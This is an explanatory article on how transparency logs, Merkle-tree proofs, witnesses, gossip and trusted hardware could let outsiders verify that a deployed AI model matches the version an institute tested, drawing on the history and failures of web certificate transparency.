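# Transparency logs and distributed ledgers for verifying AI models and deployments

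## What an outsider wants to check, and what a transparency log offers

A transparency log is a public record that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone remove or alter an existing one without detection. Website security has relied on such logs for more than a decade, and AI providers and model publishers have begun to use them for a newer problem. Suppose an independent institute tests a language model and publishes its findings. Weeks later, the provider, the company that built the model, states that this same model now answers its users. The institute's special access ended with the tests, so it now sees only text on a screen, as do users, journalists and regulators, and none of them can tell whether the statement is true.

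Tests of this kind are routine. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both teams had access for a limited period before the public release, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* from NIST, the US standards agency that includes the American institute. That institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has run more than 40 evaluations, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also give it versions with reduced safety guardrails, so a tested model can differ from the released one by design.

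Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, looked for a link between tested and served models at nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven of the nine publish quantitative safety results. Only Anthropic names the exact version it evaluated, and even Anthropic reports the highest score across several internal versions for some dangerous capabilities. The paper found no mechanism at any of the nine by which an outsider could confirm that the model behind an answer is the model in the safety document. Replies from these services include a model name, but the provider fills it in, and the name can stay the same when the model changes. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

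Testing a model's answers is an unreliable way for an outsider to check which model produced them. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several methods, including training classifiers to tell a model's text from that of a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and money. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. Asking the model its name is also unreliable, because a hidden instruction can make it give the name of another company's model. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, or use a cheaper substitute for a small share of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a newer detection test, calls that small share "the hard and economically relevant regime", because the provider saves money while most answers stay genuine.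 Honest providers make detection harder still, because they choose their own sampling settings and rarely document them.

Outside tests do catch crude substitutions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Of 24 model endpoints (the addresses that programs send requests to), 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers with the known response patterns of different models. A Google model that scored 83.82% on a medical benchmark through Google's own service scored about 37% through the resellers. An audit of three resellers provides little evidence about the large AI companies, and Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as evidence of substitution, not proof. A pass isn't conclusive either, because the reseller can change the model the next day.

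The provider's statement, that the tested model now answers its users, contains several claims, and some can be true while others are false. An outsider would want to ask:

- Is there a public record of the tested model at all?
- Is the history of that record intact, or has someone deleted or rewritten an entry since the test?
- Does everyone see the same record, or does the institute see one version and the users another?
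- Which exact model does the entry identify? A product name can cover many sets of weights (the numbers that training produces), and the answers also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider gives the model.
- Does the machine that answers users run that model?
- Did the provider record everything it ran, including a version that it served for one weekend or to a few customers?
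- Is the recorded model acceptable? An accurate entry for a dangerous model does nothing to make the model safe.

*Transparency Logs*, a guide from the open-source project transparency.dev, says that verifying a log means checking that an entry is in the log, that the log has only grown, that all users see the same entries, and that the entries contain no sign of wrongdoing. Standard software can do the first three checks, which test the conduct of the log's operator. The fourth requires someone who understands the entries. The guide warns that people often do only some of the checks and believe they have done them all. Even all four are not enough to verify the provider's claim, because the exact identity of the model, the link to the running machine and the completeness of the record depend on arrangements outside the log.

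### Digests and signatures

To engineers, an artifact is any file or set of files that someone can release or run, such as a model's weights, a system prompt, or the software that serves the model. To identify one exactly, they use a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. The same bytes always give the same digest, and nobody can in practice find two different files that share one. SHA-256, a common choice, gives a 256-bit digest for a one-line prompt or for hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Hash functions can become insecure, though. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) recounts that SHA-1, an older function, was a reasonable choice in 1995, but that by 2017 researchers had shown a practical way to create two different files with the same digest.

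A digest also serves as a commitment. Once the institute has published the digest of the weights it tested, the provider cannot pass off other weights as the tested ones to anyone who can hash the files. The digest does not reveal the weights, so a company can publish it while keeping the model secret. The model-hosting company Replicate already labels each version of a model with a digest of its contents, which Abraham and Bucknall cite as evidence that fixed identifiers are practical. But users get the digest from Replicate, and they still have to trust that its machines run the matching files.

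A digital signature ties a statement to its author. The signer publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret, using it to sign a file or statement. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. The signer cannot later disown the statement without admitting that someone stole the key.

Signatures alone don't prevent a provider from giving different statements to different recipients. Suppose the provider signs a statement that its model has digest A and gives it to the institute, then signs another with digest B and sends it to a single customer. Both signatures are valid, so the customer's software accepts the model with digest B. The institute and the customer would discover the mismatch if they compared statements, but they have no reason to do so and may not know of each other.

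A log makes the comparison possible without a meeting. If the customer's software accepts only statements that appear in a public log, the provider has to publish the statement with digest B there, where the institute can find it. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes logging signatures for freely downloadable models so that users who download a given version can be sure of getting the same files as everyone else. The attacker may be someone other than the publisher. Researchers had found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, and such tokens could let a stranger upload a malicious model under someone else's name.

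### From DigiNotar to AI models

The idea comes from the certificates that secure the web. When a browser connects to a bank, it must check that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank. A company called a certificate authority vouches for the key by signing a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to its public key. Browsers trust many authorities, and a wrongly issued certificate from any of them could make a fake site look genuine.

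In June 2011 an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and on July 10 issued the first false certificate. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, investigated the break-in and identified 531 false certificates, a list they did not regard as complete. One certificate covered every domain name directly under google.com. Attackers used it to place themselves between Google and its users, where they could read the traffic. The investigators counted 298,140 affected IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

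DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on July 19 and revoked the false certificates it could find, but *Operation Black Tulip*, an account by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, points out that it did not promptly tell its customers or the government. It also missed the Google certificate that the attackers were about to use. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) found that the certificate's serial number did not appear in the company's records. DigiNotar kept its log files on the servers that the intruder controlled, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found evidence of tampering, so the absence of a suspicious entry proved nothing. The certificate stayed valid for seven weeks and came to light in late August, when a user in Iran posted on a Google forum about a warning from the Chrome browser; DigiNotar later went bankrupt.

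The signature on the Google certificate was valid throughout. Only Google could have recognised the certificate as false at a glance, but it had no place to look for certificates that carried its name.

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specified a system of public logs to which certificate authorities submit their certificates. Browsers reject certificates without a log's signed receipt, and website owners search the logs for certificates they never requested. Under that rule, the intruder at DigiNotar would have had to publish the false Google certificate where Google could see it, or browsers would have rejected it. Chrome has required logging for all new certificates since April 2018, and Firefox on desktop since February 2025.

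The method is not specific to certificates and could be used for any binary data, as Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. The Go programming language has a log that ties each version of a software module to one digest. After the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, the Sigstore project began logging developers' signatures on open-source software. Messaging services have adopted related logs for their users' encryption keys, so that a service cannot secretly give one user a false key for another. Meiklejohn and colleagues extended Sigstore to AI models and released their signing tool as an open-source library.

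### Detection and deterrence

A transparency log does not prevent misconduct. Both versions of the certificate standard state that an authority can still issue and log a false certificate, which browsers will accept until the site's owner notices. In the running example, the provider can still swap the model. If it logs the replacement, anyone who reads the log can see that a new model has appeared. If it doesn't log the replacement, software that requires a log entry will refuse to connect. This refusal is the only preventive measure, and it blocks only unlogged artifacts.

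The transparency.dev guide compares a log to security cameras in a shop. A guard who watches the footage live can stop a thief from getting away. Otherwise, the recording only helps to reconstruct the theft.

How well a log deters misconduct depends on how soon someone checks it and what consequences follow. The certificate standards leave those consequences to existing business arrangements, such as revoking the certificate or removing the authority from browsers' lists. After Symantec, a certificate authority, was found to have issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, Google's Chrome required all new Symantec certificates to be logged from June 2016, almost two years before it required the same of every authority. It is less clear who could put similar pressure on an AI provider, particularly one that also makes the app people use to reach the model.

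### Who does what

Designs for transparency logs divide the work among several roles, and one organisation can fill more than one of them.

| Role | Task | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Submits an artifact's digest to the log, usually with a signature | The AI provider |
| Log operator | Stores the entries in order and signs checkpoints, which state the log's current size and a single digest that commits to every entry | The provider or, better, a separate organisation |
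| Client | Relies on the log and refuses artifacts without proof of logging | The user's app |
| Monitor | Downloads the entries and judges whether their contents are acceptable | The institute or a watchdog group |
| Witness | Co-signs a checkpoint only if it extends the last one that the witness saw | Independent organisations, which need no knowledge of AI |

The client does the least work. It requests a short proof, built from a tree of digests called a Merkle tree, and need not download the log. A monitor has to fetch every entry, even to watch only one provider, because an ordinary search service could omit an incriminating entry. Witnesses exist because a log operator might show different histories to different readers. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling concede that their standard does not solve this problem and that its users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

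### Trusted hardware

A log entry identifies files but doesn't show that a provider's machine is running them. An institute that tests a model over a remote connection has a similar problem, because it never holds the weights and so cannot compute their digest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes special hardware that would hash the weights and serving code during the evaluation and again in deployment, so that a verifier could compare the results. In mid-2025, the paper estimated that this was one to four years away and left open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

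A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer whose memory is protected by hardware. It is designed so that even an administrator with full control of the operating system cannot read or change what runs inside. At start-up, the TEE records a digest of its software and configuration, called the measurement, which can cover a model's weights indirectly. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service whose measured software contains a fixed list of digests for the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. A loader checks the separately downloaded files against this list before the model can start. Anyone who knows the measurement therefore also knows which weights the software will accept.

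Remote attestation sends the measurement to someone elsewhere who wants to check it. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The recipient checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value. A fresh random number in each report prevents anyone from reusing an old report. A log can supply the expected value. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies this approach to a public agency that uses AI to assess grant applications. The agency signs a list of approved digests for the model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software, and stores it in a transparency log before any assessment begins. An independent verifier then compares the processor's report with the logged list. Applicants never see the model and don't have to trust the agency about which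 model assessed them, but they do have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

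## How a log proves that nothing was removed or changed

The simplest way to catch an operator who edits old entries is to keep a copy of the log, download the log again later, and compare the two. The Merkle tree makes the second download unnecessary. A reader who kept one digest from an earlier visit needs only a few dozen more to check that no older entry has changed.

### The Merkle tree

According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, Ralph Merkle introduced the Merkle tree in his 1979 doctoral thesis as part of a digital signature scheme. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapted it to logs that keep growing. Its main addition was a short proof that an old version of a log forms the beginning of a newer one. Certificate Transparency adopted the idea with minor changes.

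In the second version of the certificate standard, RFC 9162, Laurie and colleagues build the tree in the same way as in the first, RFC 6962. Write H for the hash function and || for joining two strings of bytes end to end. The tree then needs two rules:

```
leaf       = H(0x00 || entry)
inner node = H(0x01 || left || right)
```

The log's software hashes each entry to make a leaf, hashes neighbouring leaves together in pairs, and repeats this at each level until one hash remains, called the root hash. When the number of entries isn't a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, the right branch takes the rest, and the same rule applies inside each branch. Seven entries split into four and three, and the three split into two and one. The number of entries alone determines the shape of the tree, so an operator can't build two differently shaped trees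 from the same entries.

The prefix bytes, 0x00 for leaves and 0x01 for inner nodes, prevent anyone from presenting one as the other. Without them, a log holding two entries with leaf digests a and b would have the root hash H(a || b). Someone could then present the 64-byte string a || b as an entry, and its leaf digest would also be H(a || b). A log with two genuine entries would have the same root hash as a log with one meaningless entry, and the operator could prove the inclusion of something that nobody ever submitted. With the prefixes, the hash inputs for leaves and inner nodes start with different bytes, so they can never be equal.

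### A log of seven model releases

Suppose a provider has logged seven releases, R1 to R7, and the institute tested R4. The leaf digests are a to g, and each inner node below is named after the leaves it covers.

```
                  root
               /        \
          abcd            efg
         /    \          /   \
      ab       cd      ef     g
     /  \     /  \    /  \    |
    a    b   c    d  e    f   |
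    |    |   |    |  |    |   |
    R1   R2  R3   R4 R5   R6  R7
```

A user's app wants to check that the tested model, R4, is in the log. It already has the entry R4 and the log's checkpoint for size seven. The log's server sends an inclusion proof of three digests: c, ab and efg. The app computes the rest:

```
d    = H(0x00 || R4)
cd   = H(0x01 || c || d)
abcd = H(0x01 || ab || cd)
root = H(0x01 || abcd || efg)
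```

If the last line equals the root hash in the checkpoint, R4 is the fourth entry of the log. The app uses the entry's position and the size of the log to work out whether each digest belongs on the left or the right, so the operator can't choose the order. To pass off another model as the fourth entry, the operator would need different inputs that lead to the same root hash, which would require two different inputs to have the same digest at some level of the tree.

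The institute has a different question. It saved a checkpoint before its tests, when the log held three releases, and wants to know whether anyone has altered those three since. The old tree had only the leaves a, b and c, so its root hash was H(0x01 || ab || c). The server now sends a consistency proof of four digests: c, d, ab and efg. From these, the institute rebuilds both root hashes:

```
old root = H(0x01 || ab || c)

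cd       = H(0x01 || c || d)
abcd     = H(0x01 || ab || cd)
new root = H(0x01 || abcd || efg)
```

The old root must match the saved checkpoint, and the new root must match the current one. Both calculations use the digests ab and c, which cover the first three releases. If the provider had replaced R2 after the institute's visit, the new tree would contain a different value of ab. The value of ab that gives the old root would then not give the new one, so the operator could not find four digests that satisfy both calculations.

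Some consistency proofs are shorter. If the institute had saved its checkpoint at four releases, its saved root hash would be abcd, and it would need only efg to compute the new root.

Readers need both an inclusion proof and a consistency proof. Crosby and Wallach point out that an inclusion proof shows only that an entry is in the log that a particular checkpoint describes. An operator could build a new log just to produce that proof. The consistency proof connects that checkpoint to one the reader saw earlier. When both proofs hold, any entry the reader could have checked against the old checkpoint is still in the same place under the new one.

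### The size of a proof

For a log with N entries, an inclusion proof needs at most log₂ N digests, rounded up, and a consistency proof needs at most one more. Doubling the number of entries raises each limit by one digest. In the example with seven releases, the inclusion proof has three digests and the consistency proof has four, both within these limits. For a log with a billion entries, an inclusion proof needs about 30 digests, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes per digest.

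Older tamper-evident logs used a hash chain, in which each new digest covers the new entry and the previous digest. Changing an old entry changes every later digest, so a chain exposes tampering as reliably as a tree does. But to connect an old entry to the latest digest, a reader has to recompute every digest in between. Crosby and Wallach compared the two methods for a log of 80 million events. A chain could need 800 megabytes of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, while their tree-based prototype needed 3 kilobytes. The digests alone for a tree of that size would take less than 1 kilobyte. The prototype added 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, with most of the time spent on signatures.

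The saving hardly matters for a log of one AI company's releases. Anyone could download a full log of DeepSeek's releases, for example, so a hash chain would be enough. The tree becomes useful when many publishers share a log, or when the log records every build of the serving software.

### What the proofs assume and leave open

These checks assume that nobody can find two inputs with the same digest. If researchers find a weakness in a log's hash function, Laurie and colleagues require the operator to freeze the log and start another, rather than switch the existing log to a better function.

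A consistency proof also works only if the reader already holds a checkpoint. Someone visiting the log for the first time can verify that R4 is there today, but has no evidence of what the log contained yesterday. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* therefore has each client store the latest size and root hash it has accepted. When the client needs a newer entry, it fetches the current checkpoint, requests a consistency proof from the stored one, and stops if the proof fails. An operator who has given this client a false history must keep extending it for as long as the client returns. But the client can't discover the deception alone, because finding a split view requires comparing checkpoints with other readers.

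Crosby and Wallach write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing," because an operator who knows that nobody will examine a certain entry or checkpoint can tamper with it without being caught. Their design relies on at least one incorruptible auditor, and on clients who pass each new checkpoint to auditors at once, before they have a chance to collude with the operator.

If an operator signs two contradictory checkpoints, anyone can verify the contradiction, but a server that doesn't respond leaves no such evidence, and an outsider can't easily tell censorship from an overloaded machine. Laurie and colleagues advise monitors to treat entries that stay unavailable for an extended period as misbehaviour, but don't say how long that is. A slow server can also defeat monitoring. In the mailing-list thread *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* (2025), Bas Westerbaan reported that his monitor was about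 100 million entries behind. It was reading 70 entries per second from the log and needed about 120 to keep up, so it was falling behind by more than four million entries a day.

Nor do the proofs reveal anything about a model that the provider served but never logged.

### Promised and actual inclusion

Browsers usually accept a signed certificate timestamp, which is weaker than an inclusion proof. The log can return one immediately when a certificate authority submits a certificate. The timestamp is the operator's promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay, which is usually 24 hours. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, explains that this spared authorities from having to wait for the log before issuing a certificate.

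In the meantime, browsers accept a certificate that no monitor can find. According to Laurie and colleagues, this can last up to twice the merge delay, because a log may also answer requests with a checkpoint as old as the merge delay. If an AI app accepted such receipts, a change of model could go unseen for up to two days. The provider could swap in another model on Friday evening, and the institute might not be able to see the change in the log until Sunday evening.

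Anyone who holds a receipt can ask for an inclusion proof once the delay has passed. If the log can't supply one, the signed receipt is evidence that the operator broke its promise. But a browser that asks for a proof reveals to the log operator which site its user has visited, and few such requests arrive. In *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues*, a discussion that Blevins (2025) opened, Luke Valenta of Cloudflare reported that the company's Nimbus logs received just over 3,000 requests for inclusion proofs by digest in one week, and more than a billion requests for entries. On the web, then, monitors that download every entry do most of the checking.

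Newer logs remove the delay by adding a certificate to the tree before they return a receipt, which makes the submitter wait slightly longer. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, spent a year testing such logs, and *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) notes that their effective merge delay is zero. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes a certificate format with public logging built in. AI providers have little reason to copy the older arrangement, since a company that releases a model every few weeks can wait a few seconds for an inclusion proof.

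### How logs have failed

Andrew Ayer runs Cert Spotter, a service that monitors certificate logs. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, he counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log's life.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates with receipts never entered the tree | 6 | 6 |
| The log missed its merge deadline | 5 | 0 |
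| The log was down for several days | 5 | 3 |
| The operator signed an inconsistent checkpoint | 4 | 4 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry was inconsistent | 1 | 1 |
| Someone compromised the private key | 1 | 1 |

Only one of the 23 failures had a security compromise as its root cause. Ayer attributes six to software that issues receipts before updating the tree, and suspects the same cause in four more. Another six came from unsuitable storage, mainly databases that were hard to repair or too slow to read. In 2020 an operator mistakenly connected a test log to the live system and ruined two logs. Ayer recommends that a log return a receipt only after it has signed and stored a new checkpoint, that operators keep the data in plain files, and that log software guard against configuration mistakes. Ayer estimates that these measures would have prevented 12 to 18 of the failures.

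A failure in 2021 shows that one wrong bit is enough to change a log's root hash. On June 30, Cert Spotter downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert, and computed their root hash. The result did not match the checkpoint that the log had published for that size. Andrew Ayer describes the search for the cause in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021). The digest of entry 65,562,066 was missing from the tree. Ayer flipped the bits of the correct digest one at a time until the result matched a digest in the tree, which showed that a single bit was wrong. His message to the mailing list shows both versions of the digest, and the first byte is b6 in hexadecimal where it should be b7. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably flipped the bit before the operator signed the checkpoint.

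DigiCert could not repair the log. It would have had to find a certificate that produced the faulty digest, which is computationally infeasible, or sign a second checkpoint for the same log size with a different root hash, which would have looked exactly like the evidence of tampering that monitors search for. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) announced that Chrome would retire the log from July 21 and stressed that nothing suggested DigiCert was at fault. The check had caught one wrong bit in a log of more than 65 million entries, but it could not show whether the cause was an accident or an attack, and the remedy in either case was to retire the log.

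Web users didn't notice, because browser policies already allowed for such failures. Chrome and Apple require receipts from at least two logs, and more for long-lived certificates. Only one receipt has to come from a log that is still approved at the time of the visit; the others count if their logs were approved when they issued them. If an AI app relied on a single log and that log failed, the app would have to either refuse the genuine model or connect without the check.

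Heavy read traffic can also bring a log down. In April 2025, requests for entries overloaded the database of another DigiCert log, Yeti 2025, and the log could no longer add new certificates to its tree. DigiCert stopped accepting submissions to avoid breaking its merge promise, added 12 database servers, and reopened the log on May 2. In July, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced the log's retirement after "unrecoverable errors".

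### Logs as static files

The older certificate logs compute an answer to each request from a database. Every proof is different, so web caches, which store copies of popular files, do little to reduce the server's load. The cloud costs of Let's Encrypt's older logs were approaching seven figures a year, Aas writes, and a log covering six months of certificates took up 7 to 10 terabytes.

Newer logs publish the tree as static files called tiles. In the certificate version, a tile holds up to 256 digests or 256 entries, and a full tile never changes, so any file server or cache can deliver it. A tile of digests covers eight levels of the tree but stores only the lowest, because the client can compute the others. To check an entry, the client downloads the tiles containing the digests it needs and assembles the proof itself. The hashing and the proofs remain the same, as transparency.dev's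 *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* emphasises. Clients download more data with tiles. For a log of 100 million entries, *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* calculates about 24 kilobytes per proof, where the digests alone would take less than one kilobyte. But clients can keep the tiles and reuse them for other proofs.

The Go language's module log used tiles before certificate logs did. Filippo Valsorda, who led the design of tiled certificate logs, estimated that running one on a single server costs about $10,000 a year, according to McPherrin. A log of AI models would have far fewer entries, so a university or watchdog group could probably afford to run one, and users would not have to depend on the provider's own log. Let's Encrypt has replaced its older logs with tiled ones. Other operators still run the old kind, and *Optimizing RFC 6962 CT Log Data Acquisition Efficiency* (Yang, 2026)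 describes the same trouble with caches and databases and suggests borrowing the tile format.

Rekor, the Sigstore project's log, is more directly relevant to AI because Sigstore's tools can also sign models. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a version built on tiles, whose first public log dates from October 2025. This version collects submissions for a few seconds, adds them to the tree together, and returns an inclusion proof with each response. Sigstore advises publishers to store that proof with the artifact and its signature so that users don't have to request it from the log later.

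Sigstore had planned to make v2 the default and eventually freeze v1, but it explains in a later post that it will keep v1 as the default public log "for the foreseeable future". Moving to v2 requires changes to the programs that use the log, and moving to quantum-resistant signatures will require more, so keeping v1 as the default may spare users one of the two disruptions. Anyone can choose v2, but publishers who sign with the default settings still write to v1.

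## How everyone can be sure of seeing the same log

Inclusion and consistency proofs tie a reader to one tree, but they don't show that anyone else has the same tree. Suppose the provider runs its own log, which holds six releases, R1 to R6. It now wants to serve an untested model, X, to a single customer without the institute noticing. It builds two trees that share the first six entries and differ in the seventh:

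```
institute's root = H(0x01 || abcd || H(0x01 || ef || g))
customer's root  = H(0x01 || abcd || H(0x01 || ef || x))
```

Here g is the leaf digest of the official seventh release, R7, and x is the leaf digest of X. The provider signs a checkpoint of size seven for each tree. When the customer's app requests proof that X is in the log, it receives the digests ef and abcd, which it combines with x to compute the root hash in its checkpoint. If the app saved a checkpoint at size six, a consistency proof made of abcd, ef and x also succeeds. The institute's same checks on its own tree succeed too.

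### Split views and rollbacks

In a split view, the log operator signs checkpoints for two trees, neither of which extends the other, and shows them to different readers. More generally, *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) explains that if clients communicate only with the server, it can keep a separate log for each client and run each one correctly.

The operator can never merge the two trees. It can add new releases to both, but every later root hash will depend on x in the customer's tree and on g in the institute's. McMillion (2026), in a draft standard for logs of messaging keys, calls such a fork "permanent and easily detectable", but it is easy to detect only for someone who holds checkpoints from both trees.

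In a rollback, the operator shows a reader an old but genuine checkpoint as if it were current. The provider could log X openly as the seventh entry but keep giving the institute the checkpoint for size six. The customer's app would find X in the log, while the institute would see no new release. The two checkpoints don't conflict, since a consistency proof connects them. The operator can end the deception at any time by showing the institute the newer checkpoint and blaming the delay on a slow server.

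A public certificate log has served old checkpoints in this way. In the January 2024 thread *get-sth inconsistent in nimbus2024 ?*, Bret McGee reported that the outdated checkpoints had valid signatures and that the log never gave two root hashes for the same size. A reader who has stored a newer checkpoint will notice that the log has shrunk, but a first-time visitor won't, nor will a reader who sees only that the log seems to have stopped growing. In *Preventing transparency log key misuse with confidential computing*, Sachde (2024) points out that protected hardware alone doesn't rule out rollbacks, because the operator can restore an old copy of the database that the trusted software uses.

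### Comparing checkpoints

Two readers can expose a split view by comparing checkpoints, a practice known as gossip. Different root hashes for the same log size prove a split view. If the sizes differ, the readers need a consistency proof from the log, and a dishonest operator can stop responding, as *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) notes.

The designers of Certificate Transparency expected browsers to gossip but left the method to a separate document. According to Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023), the internet's standards body worked on that document but abandoned it, and the blog's author knows of no browser that implemented gossip. Browsers have no ordinary way to find and contact one another. Fetching a consistency proof also raises the same privacy problem as fetching an inclusion proof. An AI app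 would probably reveal less, since a request to a provider's log shows which model version someone uses, not which websites they visit.

Researchers have tried to get around these obstacles. The 2015 protocol lets browsers and web servers exchange checkpoints during normal visits, so an attack on a whole country can be detected once an affected browser reaches a server outside the attack. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposes having routers collect the checkpoints that pass through them unencrypted. This method detects a split view only afterwards, when the victim may already have relied on the false entry.

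Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used an automated prover to test what gossip adds to certificate logs and found that users still have to assume the log is honest. Gossip can't expose a log that signs a receipt for a certificate but never adds the certificate to any tree, because all readers still see the same tree. Treitz found that auditing receipts can remove this assumption. Google runs a monitor that collects receipts from Chrome users and checks that the certificates are in the logs. But Chrome checks only a small share of connections, and an objection raised in Educated Guesswork is that the public has to trust Google to do the auditing.

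Gossip works on a small scale. The Go language's tools store the latest checkpoint of the module log on each developer's computer. Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor* lets a developer upload that checkpoint with one command and returns an assessment. As of February 2026, the service had verified all 50,138,204 entries it had seen in the log. It can only help developers who run the command.

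*VCT* (2026) applies gossip to conversations with language models. A user's phone and laptop exchange the signed root hashes of the account's history over an encrypted channel and pause all conversations while they compare them. If the hashes differ, the provider has shown the devices different histories. Because the comparison covers only one person's devices, it can't reveal whether another customer is getting a different model.

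*Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) extends gossip to a user's contacts, for instance in a messaging app. However, messages between contacts pass through the server they want to check. Signing the messages helps until a user loses her phone and needs a new key. The server can then give her contacts a fake key and cut her off. In *Fortress*, she therefore meets one contact in person, and the others accept the new key only after a majority of her contacts have confirmed it. The proof assumes that every user is online in every round, and Kucherenko and colleagues don't consider the protocol ready for use. It would also suit chatbots poorly, since most of their users have no contacts inside the app.

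### How a witness works

Gossip doesn't work for a reader whom the attacker has isolated. Dahlberg (2026), in *Follow up from weekly meet*, gives the example of the San Bernardino case, in which the FBI wanted Apple to write special software for a single seized iPhone. A phone in an evidence room can't compare checkpoints with anyone, but it could reject any update whose checkpoint lacks co-signatures from independent witnesses.

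The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification that several log projects share, sets out the exchange:

1. The log operator signs a new checkpoint and sends it to the witness. It adds the size of the checkpoint that the witness last co-signed and a consistency proof from that size to the new one.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature against the key it has on file for that log, and rejects logs it doesn't know.
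3. The witness compares the stated old size with its own record. If they differ, it replies with the size it has, and the operator must supply a proof from there.
4. The witness checks the consistency proof. If the log hasn't grown, the root hash must equal the one on record. The witness refuses any checkpoint smaller than its record.
5. The witness saves the new checkpoint and then returns a co-signature with the current time.

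A witness that last saved a tree of six releases could accept either of the provider's two seven-release trees. Once it has saved one, it will reject the other.

That protection depends on the witness checking and saving each checkpoint in a single step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both pass the check. If the witness saved the larger checkpoint first and the smaller one second, its record would end at the smaller one, and it could later sign a different version of the entries after that point.

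Witnessing takes little work because a witness keeps only the latest checkpoint for each log and never needs to look at the entries. The operator attaches the co-signatures to the checkpoint, so the customer's app can check them offline, together with the inclusion proof. In the 2020 design by Meiklejohn and colleagues, each client had to collect signatures from the witnesses itself. Under the newer protocol, clients don't contact witnesses, so the witnesses don't learn who is using the log.

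The delay is also small. Meiklejohn and colleagues simulated a network in which every message took a tenth of a second. In two of their three settings, enough witnesses accepted a new checkpoint in less than half a second. In the third, which had few witnesses and less reliable ones, it took about three seconds.

### How many signatures are enough

An honest witness never signs two conflicting checkpoints. Suppose a client knows n witnesses and requires signatures from k of them. Two conflicting checkpoints need 2k signatures, but there are only n witnesses, so at least 2k − n must have signed both. Each of these must be dishonest, or someone must have stolen its keys or corrupted its records.

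With seven witnesses and five required signatures, any two sets of five signers share at least 2 × 5 − 7 = 3 witnesses. An operator with three corrupt witnesses can get five signatures on each of two conflicting trees by having the corrupt witnesses sign both and showing each tree to a different pair of the four honest witnesses. With only two corrupt witnesses, each tree would need three honest signatures, or six in total, but only five witnesses are honest. The log can keep running with two witnesses offline.

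| Signatures required out of seven | Corrupt witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 |

Requiring three signatures gives no protection, because the operator can show one tree to three honest witnesses and another tree to three others.

Meiklejohn and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which gives the same threshold of five for seven witnesses with up to two dishonest ones. They also consider dishonest witnesses that ignore requests. If two do so, the other five must all be online whenever the log needs signatures, so the allowance of two has to cover dishonest and offline witnesses together. The researchers call perfect uptime unrealistic, and their simulations assume a smaller share of dishonest witnesses.

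The arithmetic only works if all readers use the same list of witnesses. If the customer's app and the institute used separate lists, the operator could show the witnesses on each list a different tree without corrupting any of them. AI providers often make the app as well as the model and could choose the app's witnesses, so the institute would need to know which list the app contains.

Witnesses also see only digests, so an operator could obtain co-signatures for a tree and then withhold its entries from monitors. The 2020 proof therefore assumes at least one honest mirror, a party that keeps a full copy of the log. The specification *Transparency Log Cosignatures* allows a witness to vouch for more than consistency, for example that it has also copied the log.

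### Shared owners, outdated clients and isolated readers

Seven witnesses with one owner give customers no more protection against that owner than one witness would. Coproduct's *Split-Trust* proposes that a company run its own witnesses in several data centres. This protects the company against a stolen key or a failure in one region, but the company can still make all of its witnesses sign two conflicting trees.

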